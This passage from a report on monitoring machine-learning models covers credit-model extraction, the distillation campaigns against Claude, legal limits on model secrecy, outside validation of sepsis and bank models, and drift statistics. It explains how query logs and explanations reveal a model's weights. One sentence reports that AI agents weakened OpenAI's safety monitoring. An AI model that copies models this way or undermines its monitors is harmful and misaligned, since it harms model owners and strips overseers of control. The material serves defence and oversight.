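Applicant A has zero for both inputs, so the constant is −3.0. B's extra €5,000 of debt adds 1.0, or 0.2 per thousand euros. C's two missed payments add another 1.4, or 0.7 each. Anyone who does this arithmetic can score every future applicant without the supplier.

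A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 rows are enough to copy it if each adds information the others lack. The lender's log gains 40,000 rows a month, about 1,900 times that number.

Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions, which they had trained on public data, by querying them. Each copy took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same answer as the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, a copy would have cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries depended on how many variables the model used, so a model trained on ten million loans would be no harder to copy than one trained on a thousand with the same variables.

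Other types of model took more work. The researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, on German credit data and put it on a commercial service called BigML. Copying it took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. They chose each query based on earlier answers, which someone reading a log cannot do. For small neural networks, however, random inputs were enough, and an average of 5,410 queries produced copies that agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. A month of the lender's log would give a copier over seven times as many rows. But real applicants resemble one another more than random inputs do, so the copy would probably be least accurate for unusual people.

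Explanations speed up copying because they split the log odds into a contribution from each input. One common method measures each contribution relative to an average applicant. In a logistic regression, the contribution is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If debts of €5,000 contribute 0.4 and debts of €10,000 contribute 1.4, the weight is 1.0 ÷ 5, or 0.2 per thousand euros. The average must be €3,000, because 0.2 × (5 − 3) = 0.4. Two explained rows that differ in every input would reveal all 20 weights and each input's baseline average.

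BigML's responses listed the inputs the tree had used, which is close to an explanation. Tramèr and colleagues combined that list with queries that left some inputs blank, and so needed fewer queries for seven of the eight trees they tested. The number fell from 101,057 to 29,609 for the largest tree, which was built on tax records.

### Copying large models by distillation

Large language models have billions of weights, far too many to recover with this kind of arithmetic, but part of a model can be recovered. Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using details of the probabilities the service returned. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to hinder the method.

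Companies that want a large model's abilities more often use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's skills but does not become a duplicate. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of doing so. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said DeepSeek had prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer.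 As with a credit model, an explanation gives the copier more to learn from than the answer alone.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, this time against Alibaba. It told US senators that the campaign used 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* puts the Alibaba total at 151 million exchanges by September.

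Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies claim that these companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' AI development.

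Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, put the opposing case in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and said distillation was common across the industry. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but complains of false accounts and broken terms of service, which Tian's second point does not address. His point about motive has some force, because Anthropic competes with these companies and uses its findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

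The agencies write that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not released until August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot AI includes a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. Counts of exchanges cannot show how much a copier's model improved, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. There is fairly detailed evidence that companies tried to copy Claude on a large scale, but much weaker support for the claim that their progress rests mainly on copying.

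### How monitoring protects the model

Model owners also need to monitor use, because they notice copying through unusual patterns. The copying campaign's 29 million exchanges, spread evenly over 25,000 accounts, come to 1,160 per account, or about 13 a day for three months. Many honest customers use a chatbot more than that, so a limit on each account would not have stopped the campaign. To detect such copying, the owner has to compare accounts with one another.

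Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods, sent traffic at coordinated times and followed identical patterns. A request for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

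The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, usage out of proportion to the subscription price, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. They also want model owners, cloud companies and resellers to share what they find, because copiers spread their requests over several services. This requires keeping and exchanging records about honest customers, which privacy advocates have good reason to resist. Those records can also help copiers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Hacker News, includes the claim that some copiers bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers.

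Pattern detection works less well for small models. If the lender's website showed applicants their exact scores, 21 false applications among 40,000 would be almost impossible to spot. A copier would need far more if the website showed only approval or refusal. With such answers, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy a linear model using their most precise method. That would be about 5% of the lender's monthly applications, and each false application would need a believable identity and a credit bureau file. The lender's monitoring feed is therefore probably a greater risk to the supplier than its website, because it supplies exact scores in bulk to people who don't have to pose as applicants.

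The agencies advise AI companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gains less, but this could interfere with oversight. Independent testers, like copiers, send many similar prompts on a narrow subject, so they could receive altered answers without knowing it. Their reports would then describe a worse model than the one ordinary customers use. Testers could register their accounts in advance, but the owner would then know when someone was testing the model. A lender could hardly use this defence, because an altered credit score might lead it to refuse a real applicant a loan.

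### What each safeguard costs the monitor

Rounding scores is the simplest safeguard, and its effect depends on the model. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places did nothing to stop their attack on logistic regressions with several possible outcomes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one using only the predicted category. For four of six decision trees that predicted categories, rounding to three or four places made the attack much less successful.

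Rounding scores gives the model much less protection when the log is large, because the rounding errors average out. Suppose the lender's score is a weighted sum of 20 unrelated inputs, and the lender rounds it to the nearest 10 points before sending it to the monitoring supplier. The rounding error has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. A copier who fitted the 21 unknowns (20 weights and a constant) to 40,000 rows could reproduce the original scores with a typical error of 2.9 × √(21/40,000), or about 0.07 points. Averaging also lets the monitor see drift in the average score, but individual decisions become harder to check. With a cut-off of 580, a validator who sees a rounded score of 580 cannot tell whether the applicant scored 576 and should have been refused, or 583 and should have been approved.

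Withholding fields does more to stop someone copying the model, who cannot solve for the weight of an input that never appears, but it also hides faults in that input. If the supplier had kept the length of applicants' credit histories out of the log, the lender's analyst would have seen approvals fall among under-25s but could not have traced the fall to version 3.3's treatment of short histories. The lender could check such a field on its own computers and send out only an alarm. But if the supplier calculates the field on its servers, only the supplier can check it. The lack of shared information that Rao and colleagues describe covers data and model components as well as incidents.

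Separate access roles would let the lender keep complete records without showing all of them to everyone. Most staff would see totals on a dashboard, and investigators could open individual records. Only a few named people could see exact scores and explanations together, and the lender would record each time they did. Waiting for permission could delay an investigation. If an investigator waited two days, the model would score about 2,600 more applications in the meantime.

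A contract can forbid the monitoring supplier to reconstruct the model, train another model on the log or pass the data on. This helps the owner show that it took reasonable steps to keep the model secret, and the supplier can no longer argue that it was free to study what it lawfully held. The contract is harder to enforce, because copying a model from a log leaves no trace in the original. Strict terms may also prevent useful comparisons. A supplier that monitors the same credit model for five lenders could notice that approvals fell at all five in the same week, but only if their contracts let it combine the data.

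Self-hosted tools run on the lender's own computers, so neither the log nor the model's scores need to leave them. Interviewees told Shergadwala and colleagues that such tools are harder for an outside vendor to maintain. One interviewee also said that clients of monitoring services might not disclose what they used their models for, so the vendor would have to guess which errors matter. Self-hosting can also make monitoring less independent, since the operating team may control the computers its monitor runs on. It does not protect the model supplier from the lender, which still has every input and score.

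### Legal limits on secrecy

People assessed by a model have a right to an explanation, and trade secrecy does not automatically override it. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Austria's data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company replied that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. But the information it had given her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

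A court in Vienna appointed an expert to decide what information a woman needed about the score a company had given her. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to provide scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A competitor with that list would have most of what it needed to copy the model.

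The Court of Justice of the European Union did not go that far. It ruled in February 2025 that the woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

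An explanation of that kind still reveals something about the model, though less than the formula would. If the lender tells a refused applicant that she would have succeeded with debts €1,500 lower, she knows one point exactly on the boundary between approval and refusal. For a linear model with 20 inputs, 20 suitable points would determine the whole boundary. But a copier would have to find 20 refused applicants willing to share their data, and would still not know how the model scored people away from the boundary, so the supplier can reasonably bear the risk.

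When a company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian law that denied access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because EU law requires a decision on each case. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts more work for the authorities and further questions about when and how companies should consult them. The right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, decided in 2023, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

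Officials who receive confidential information about a model have to keep it secret. Under the GDPR, the staff of data-protection authorities owe a duty of professional secrecy during and after their time in office. Article 78 of the AI Act places a similar duty on the European Commission, the authorities that supervise AI systems and others involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. Under Article 74, an authority can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found that testing and the provider's documents are not enough.

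These rules weaken the argument that a model is too valuable to show to a regulator. They do less to protect the model supplier when a private company monitors the model for the lender. Article 78 probably does not cover that company, because it works for the lender rather than helping to apply the Act, so its duty of confidentiality has to come mainly from its contract.

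## Whether independent review finds errors that builders miss

An outside reviewer needs applicants' data and some view of the model, which reduces the applicants' privacy and the builder's secrecy. Those losses are justified only if the reviewer finds faults that the builder would have missed. The best evidence comes from hospitals and banks, where outsiders have tested models that the builders had already tested.

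A reviewer might have three advantages that people tend to confuse: independence from the builder, local data, and expertise. Suppose the supplier approves version 3.3 of the credit model, and the lender's validator then discovers that it mishandles short credit histories. She may have caught the fault because she isn't paid to sell the model. She may have caught it because she tested the model on the lender's own applicants, many of them students, while the supplier used old loans from elsewhere. Or she may have spent years with credit bureau files and known what to look for. A lender that lacks independent reviewers has to change who reports to whom, but one that lacks local data could simply give the supplier a better test sample, and one that lacks expertise has to hire or train someone.

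### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. The researchers then calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing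 would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 843 of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had already begun treating many of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, one for every 38 flagged stays.

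Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The company had built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Much of the disagreement came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model can do well on that test by detecting signs that a clinician already suspects sepsis. The original model used antibiotics as an input, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list among the possible reasons for its poor results in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

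Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. An independent reviewer inside Epic, given the same billing codes and definition, would probably have reproduced the company's figure. The Michigan team was independent, but it also had a different set of patients and a clinician's understanding of when a warning is useful, so the study cannot show how much its independence contributed.

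Later outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. This wide range suggests that measured performance depends heavily on the hospital and the method of testing.

### What the revised model showed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version learns from each hospital's records and uses Sepsis-3, a published clinical definition, instead of the old outcome. Wong and colleagues tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits. The original model kept running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients.

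To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
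| Alerts for each case that began within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic's own tests had put the AUC between 0.83 and 0.86, so this time independent review largely confirmed the company's figures. Despite its obvious interest in the result, Epic had measured the model's performance fairly accurately, at least once it used a clinical definition of sepsis.

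The original model's AUC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, a gap about as large as the one between Michigan's 2021 figure and Epic's. The model, the definition of sepsis and the method of analysis were the same at every site, so differences in patients and hospital routines can explain the gap, but a conflict of interest cannot. The revised model's two weakest sites were specialist centres whose patients were sicker and developed sepsis later in their stay, which suggests that both versions did worse with such patients. The thresholds also suggest that differences between hospitals matter. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

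The outside reviewers contributed most on matters that an AUC does not measure. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. Epic also advised hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient had no complete blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases therefore caught only about 42% of the total, and that share matters more to a hospital than the AUC does.

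This study is a weaker test of independence than the 2021 study because all four health systems had tuned the model on their own patients before using it. They were partly checking their own work and could not say how an untuned version would perform. Live alerts may also have made the results look better, because a doctor who orders a culture and antibiotics in response to an alert helps create the record that later counts as sepsis. But the rate of sepsis at each site stayed close to its historical level, so this effect was probably small.

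Outside review was also slow. The first validation of the revised model at several health systems appeared more than three years after its release, when 731 hospitals were already using it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the original model, by Epic's count. Even an accurate review protects patients only if hospital managers act on it. For the same reason, SR 11-7 called for reviewers with influence as well as independence.

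### The European Central Bank's inspections

Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A model that makes loans look safer than they are lets the bank hold less capital. Between 2017 and 2019 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ran 200 on-site investigations of these models at 65 banks. The investigations covered models of the risk that borrowers default, that market prices move and that the other party to a trade fails to pay.

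The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports that inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them as severe. Of the investigations into models for loans to households and small businesses, 67% produced at least one severe finding about the estimated probability of default. Of those that also covered the estimated loss after a default, 95% produced a severe finding about that estimate.

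Banks could keep using their models, often with restrictions. The ECB estimated that those restrictions, together with model changes it approved during the review, would raise risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion. Risk-weighted assets, which count a bank's riskier assets more heavily, determine how much capital it needs. At the international minimum of 8%, the increase would require another €22 billion of capital.

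These banks already had validation units, whose job was to challenge the developers. A separate review of how 55 of the banks governed their credit models helps to explain why that was not enough. Of its 45 formal findings, 14 concerned internal validation, more than any other subject. Some banks had not made their validators independent enough within the organisation. More often, the validators lacked suitable tests and thresholds, such as those for comparing predictions with outcomes or analysing overrides, a problem that greater independence alone might not have fixed. Some internal audit departments were also short of skilled staff.

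But the 5,800 findings can't all be counted as errors that internal validators missed. The ECB chose credit models for inspection partly because they were large and partly because they seemed to perform badly. It judged performance partly on information from the bank's own validators and auditors, who may already have reported some of the faults and failed to get them fixed. The ECB's *Taming internal models* (2021) acknowledges that some findings also reflected national differences in interpreting the rules. A validator could have approved a method that local supervisors accepted but that an inspector later rejected under a new common standard. And because the inspectors were supposed to correct underestimates of risk, the rise in risk-weighted assets does not prove that all the banks' errors were in their own favour.

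Inspectors could compare banks, an advantage that no bank's validator had. After the site visits, ECB teams compared the reports, which in some cases produced additional findings. A validator who sees only one bank's method for estimating losses may not realise how unusual it is.

Banks that had improved their models before the inspectors arrived faced only moderate increases in capital. These banks may have been better run to begin with. It may also be that a bank's own staff can find and fix many faults when they know someone else will check, in which case part of the benefit of outside review comes before it begins.

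The ECB now relies more on banks' internal checks. Since 1 October, banks have been able to introduce major changes to credit-risk models shortly after applying, without waiting for the ECB's review, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026). The bank's internal control function must first confirm that the revised model follows the rules. Its decision now matters more, because the change can take effect before the ECB checks it. The ECB said in *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025) that it would gradually start more investigations of its own, which could catch some mistakes later.

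### How many hospitals check for themselves

Local checks have become more common in US hospitals, though many still do not check most of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives these figures for hospitals that used machine learning:

| Hospitals that checked all or most of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
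| For bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| After deployment | Not asked | 58.1% |

In 2024, 74% of these hospitals held more than one group or person accountable for evaluating models. About two-thirds named a special committee or task force, 60% named department heads, and 41% named IT staff. The survey did not establish whether any of these groups or people were independent of those who had built or bought the model. Only about half of the invited hospitals responded, and 15% of the users did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy, so the true rates could be lower.

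Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to report local checks than those that used a model from their record-software vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This counts against the idea that builders do not check their own work. Money may be part of the explanation, since a hospital that can afford statisticians to build a model can also have them test it. Researchers at the University of Minnesota found that hospitals with more financial resources and technical expertise were more likely both to have models and to evaluate them.

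The survey question also favours hospitals that build their own models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked whether hospitals had evaluated models "using data from their hospital or health system". A hospital that trains a model on its own patients already has local data and will usually test on some of it before launch, while a hospital that buys a model has to arrange a separate evaluation. The figures therefore measure the use of local data fairly directly, but they don't measure who found more errors.

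### Finding a fault and explaining it

Michigan's researchers compared the scores from Epic's first model with patients' records and could show that it performed badly without examining its inner workings. To explain why, they needed to know how Epic had defined its cases. Only Epic could replace the model for everyone using it. Outsiders may therefore be good at detecting a failure but still depend on the builder to diagnose and repair it.

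That dependence seems to be common. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources and found that the two most frequently reported difficulties were tracing a fault to its cause (31 sources) and organisational and skill gaps such as unclear ownership (30 sources). Adding a central function can make ownership less clear. When approvals fall among the lender's youngest applicants, the operating team may assume that the central function is investigating, while the central function waits for the operating team to explain.

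Separation can also deprive a team of the data it needs. *MLOps Challenges in Multi-Organization Setup* (Granlund, Kopponen and colleagues, 2021) describes Oravizio, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of infection, repeat surgery or death after a hip or knee replacement. The Finnish software company Solita developed it with a hospital that had more than 30,000 patient records. To protect those records, data scientists trained the model inside the hospital's isolated system and gave Solita's developers a locked copy of the finished version. Solita ran the software, but the hospital kept the data on how operations turned out, so Solita could not tell from its own data whether the predictions had come true.

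A locked model can become inaccurate even though it always gives the same output for the same patient. Granlund and colleagues argue that this consistency means the results cannot drift, but if better surgery halved the rate of infection, Oravizio would go on predicting the old rate. Solita would have no outcome data with which to detect the error. The hospital could detect it, but only if someone there compared the predictions with the outcomes. Retraining on 45,000 records improved the models somewhat, although this may have been because the sample was larger, not because surgery had changed.

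None of this justifies letting the team that runs a system control its monitor. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring, which is a reason to keep monitors out of reach of the systems they watch. An independent monitor can be protected from interference and still give the operating team every reading it needs.

### A comparison that would settle the question

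The existing studies vary the three advantages in different combinations:

| Evidence | Independence from the builder | Local data | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan study of 2021 | Tested, but not separately | Tested, but not separately | Tested, but not separately |
| Wong and colleagues | Weakly tested, because the hospitals had tuned the model | Tested by comparing four sites | Not tested |
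| ECB inspections | Outside inspectors compared with internal validators | Largely constant, because inspectors used the banks' data | Not separated from independence |
| Hospital surveys | Not measured | Measured by asking hospitals | Linked to more checking, not to more errors found |
| Granlund and colleagues | One case of separate organisations | Shows the cost of losing it | Not tested |

The evidence is strongest for using local data. There is a good argument for independent review, but nobody has measured the effect of independence by comparing equally skilled reviewers and builders working with the same data.

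A fair trial would give the same production models to operating teams and independent teams, and score both on how well they found faults planted by the organisers. The organisers would replay old records through a sealed copy of each model, so that no planted fault could harm a real applicant. One fault might turn monthly incomes into annual ones, and another might raise the error rate only for applicants under 25. Half of the teams on each side would receive the builder's test data, and the other half local data. The organisers would match the teams for experience and include some untouched records to count false alarms.

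The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose operating teams find 50% of the faults and independent teams find 70%. The organisers would need about 90 faults for each kind of team to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if several faults in one model were easy or hard to find for the same reason.

Some of the faults should be profitable for the operating team, such as one that wrongly approves thousands of loans. To recreate the conflict of interest, the organisers would need to attach a reward to the replayed results. They should also record whether each team reported what it found to someone who could stop the model, and how long the team took to identify the cause. If operating teams reported the profitable faults as often as the costly ones, a lender would do better to spend money on test data than on a separate department.

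## How much error detection can be automated

No reviewer can read 40,000 applications a month, so software has to do most of the searching for errors. The errors it can find depend on the data available, and the simplest checks need only the incoming record.

### Rules on input data

The lender might require monthly income to be between €0 and €20,000, employment type to be one of five values, and the credit bureau's figures to have today's date. Rules like these need no baseline or repayment data, so software can apply them before the model produces a score. If a feed starts putting annual income in the monthly field, an applicant who earns €2,900 a month appears to earn €34,800, and the software can hold the application. But an applicant who earns €1,500 appears to earn €18,000 and passes the check.

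A rule can also cover a whole day's applications. If 2% of applicants normally leave their income blank, a day with 1,300 records should have about 26 blanks. A day with 117 would point to a broken form or feed, even though a blank in any one record is unremarkable.

People still write most of these rules by hand, according to Naveed and colleagues. Tools such as Google's TensorFlow Data Validation reduce the work by inferring a schema (a list of expected fields, types and values) from past data. But if the past data contain a fault, the schema will include it as normal.

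Rules catch impossible values much better than plausible but wrong ones. A rule comparing the date used in each calculation with the current date could have exposed Equifax's 2022 error on the first day, but someone at the company would have had to think to write it. Lenders received only the finished scores, which could be wrong and still fall within the valid range.

### The population stability index

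Plausible errors may show up when many records are compared with a baseline. Lenders often make this comparison with the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the shares of applicants in a set of bands have moved:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here *a* is the actual share of current applicants in a band, *e* is the expected share from the baseline, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all bands. A band contributes zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount otherwise, so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another.

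Suppose the lender's advertising to students changes the incomes of its applicants as follows:

| Monthly income | Baseline share (e) | Current share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1,500 | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| €1,500 to €2,499 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| €2,500 to €3,999 | 30% | 22% | −0.08 | −0.310 | 0.025 |
| €4,000 or more | 20% | 13% | −0.07 | −0.431 | 0.030 |
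| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.139 |

As a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. The lender's PSI of 0.139 would count as a small change. These cut-offs have little statistical basis because they ignore the number of applicants and the number of bands, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains.

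Sample size has a large effect on how strict the 0.1 cut-off is. When nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of applicants approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for chance variation. With 40,000 applicants and four bands, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.0002 only 5% of the time, so the 0.1 cut-off is about 500 times as high as a test for chance would require. But at a small branch with 100 applicants and ten bands, the PSI would exceed 0.1 in about a third of months even if the applicants had not changed. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one sample but not in the other, so analysts have to merge bands or adjust the calculation in some other way.

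Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest two measures that do not depend on the number of applicants. The first, the overlap between two distributions, adds up the smaller share from each band. For the lender it is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.22 + 0.13, or 85%. A manager can understand this without knowing statistics, since it means that 15% of applicants would have to change bands to restore the baseline. The second measure averages the effect size, |a − e| / √(e(1 − e)), over the bands, weighting each by its baseline share. It comes to 0.16, above the 0.1 they recommend as the threshold for practically significant change. They based that threshold on simulated data, so it is also a convention. A lender could reasonably treat the same shift as small or significant, depending on which measure it chose.

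None of these measures shows whether the model has become less accurate. Suppose the default rates in the four income bands stay at 10%, 6%, 3% and 2%. The new mix of applicants raises the expected default rate from 5.1% to 6.2%. A model that is still right about each band will predict that rise correctly, so investigating an alarm would reveal no error. If a rise in interest rates instead doubled defaults in every band without changing who applied, the PSI would be zero.

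The index also cannot separate a change in people from a change in how they are measured. In an example from the same paper, a scorecard treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new credit company then checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign. Every potential customer now has an extra enquiry and may look riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Retraining might be the right response to a real change in applicants, but here the lender would do better to discount the marketing enquiries.

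### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and multiple alarms

The PSI depends on where the lender draws its income bands, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't need bands. For every income level, software calculates the share of applicants at or below it in the baseline and in the current data, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If both samples come from the same distribution, the gap will exceed about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) 5% of the time, where *n* and *m* are the sample sizes.

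With 40,000 applicants in each sample, that limit is 0.0096, so the test would raise an alarm if the share earning less than €2,500 rose from 50% to 51%. Larger samples make the test sensitive to even smaller changes, whether or not they matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which the proportion of men rises from 50% to 50.5% between samples of 100,000. They calculated that chance would produce a gap that large only 0.15% of the time, yet they expected most practitioners to regard the change as unimportant.

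Testing many inputs adds false alarms. If the lender tests 200 features every day at the 5% level, about ten will trigger an alarm each day even if nothing has changed. At 15 minutes per alarm, an analyst would spend two and a half hours a day investigating chance variation.

Klaise and colleagues describe two common corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 200 tests uses a 0.025% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a day to at most 5%, so the lender can expect false alarms on no more than about 18 days a year. But it also misses more real changes. If the lender compares one day's 1,300 applicants with a baseline of 40,000, the smallest gap that triggers an alarm rises from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points. The other correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. It misses fewer changes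 than Bonferroni when many features have shifted, as they would if a credit bureau's whole feed broke.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also requires values with a natural order, so it does not suit a field that records whether someone applied online, by phone or in a branch. Testing features one at a time can miss a change in how they relate to each other. Incomes and debts might each have the same distribution as last year even though the largest debts now belong to the people with the lowest incomes. Tests that compare whole records can detect this, but they need more computing power and more careful tuning.

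### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy from its own predicted probabilities. These probabilities must be calibrated, so that, for example, about 10% of loan applicants given a 10% chance of default actually default. If the model predicts whichever outcome is more likely, its chance of being right about an applicant is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of default. Averaging that figure over all applicants gives an estimate of accuracy without repayment records.

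Here is the calculation for four applicants, before and after an unexpected rise in interest rates that the model does not take into account:

| Applicant | Model's probability of default | Prediction | Estimated chance of being right | True probability after the rise | True chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Repay | 98% | 5% | 95% |
| B | 10% | Repay | 90% | 25% | 75% |
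| C | 40% | Repay | 60% | 65% | 35% |
| D | 75% | Default | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Average | | | 80.75% | | 72.5% |

The method works well when only the mix of applicants changes. If someone like C replaced A, the estimate would correctly fall to 71.25%, because C's outcome is harder to predict. After the rise in interest rates, however, the same four people receive the same scores, so the estimate stays at 80.75% while the true figure drops to 72.5%. This is concept drift, which the estimate cannot reflect because it uses only the model's scores.

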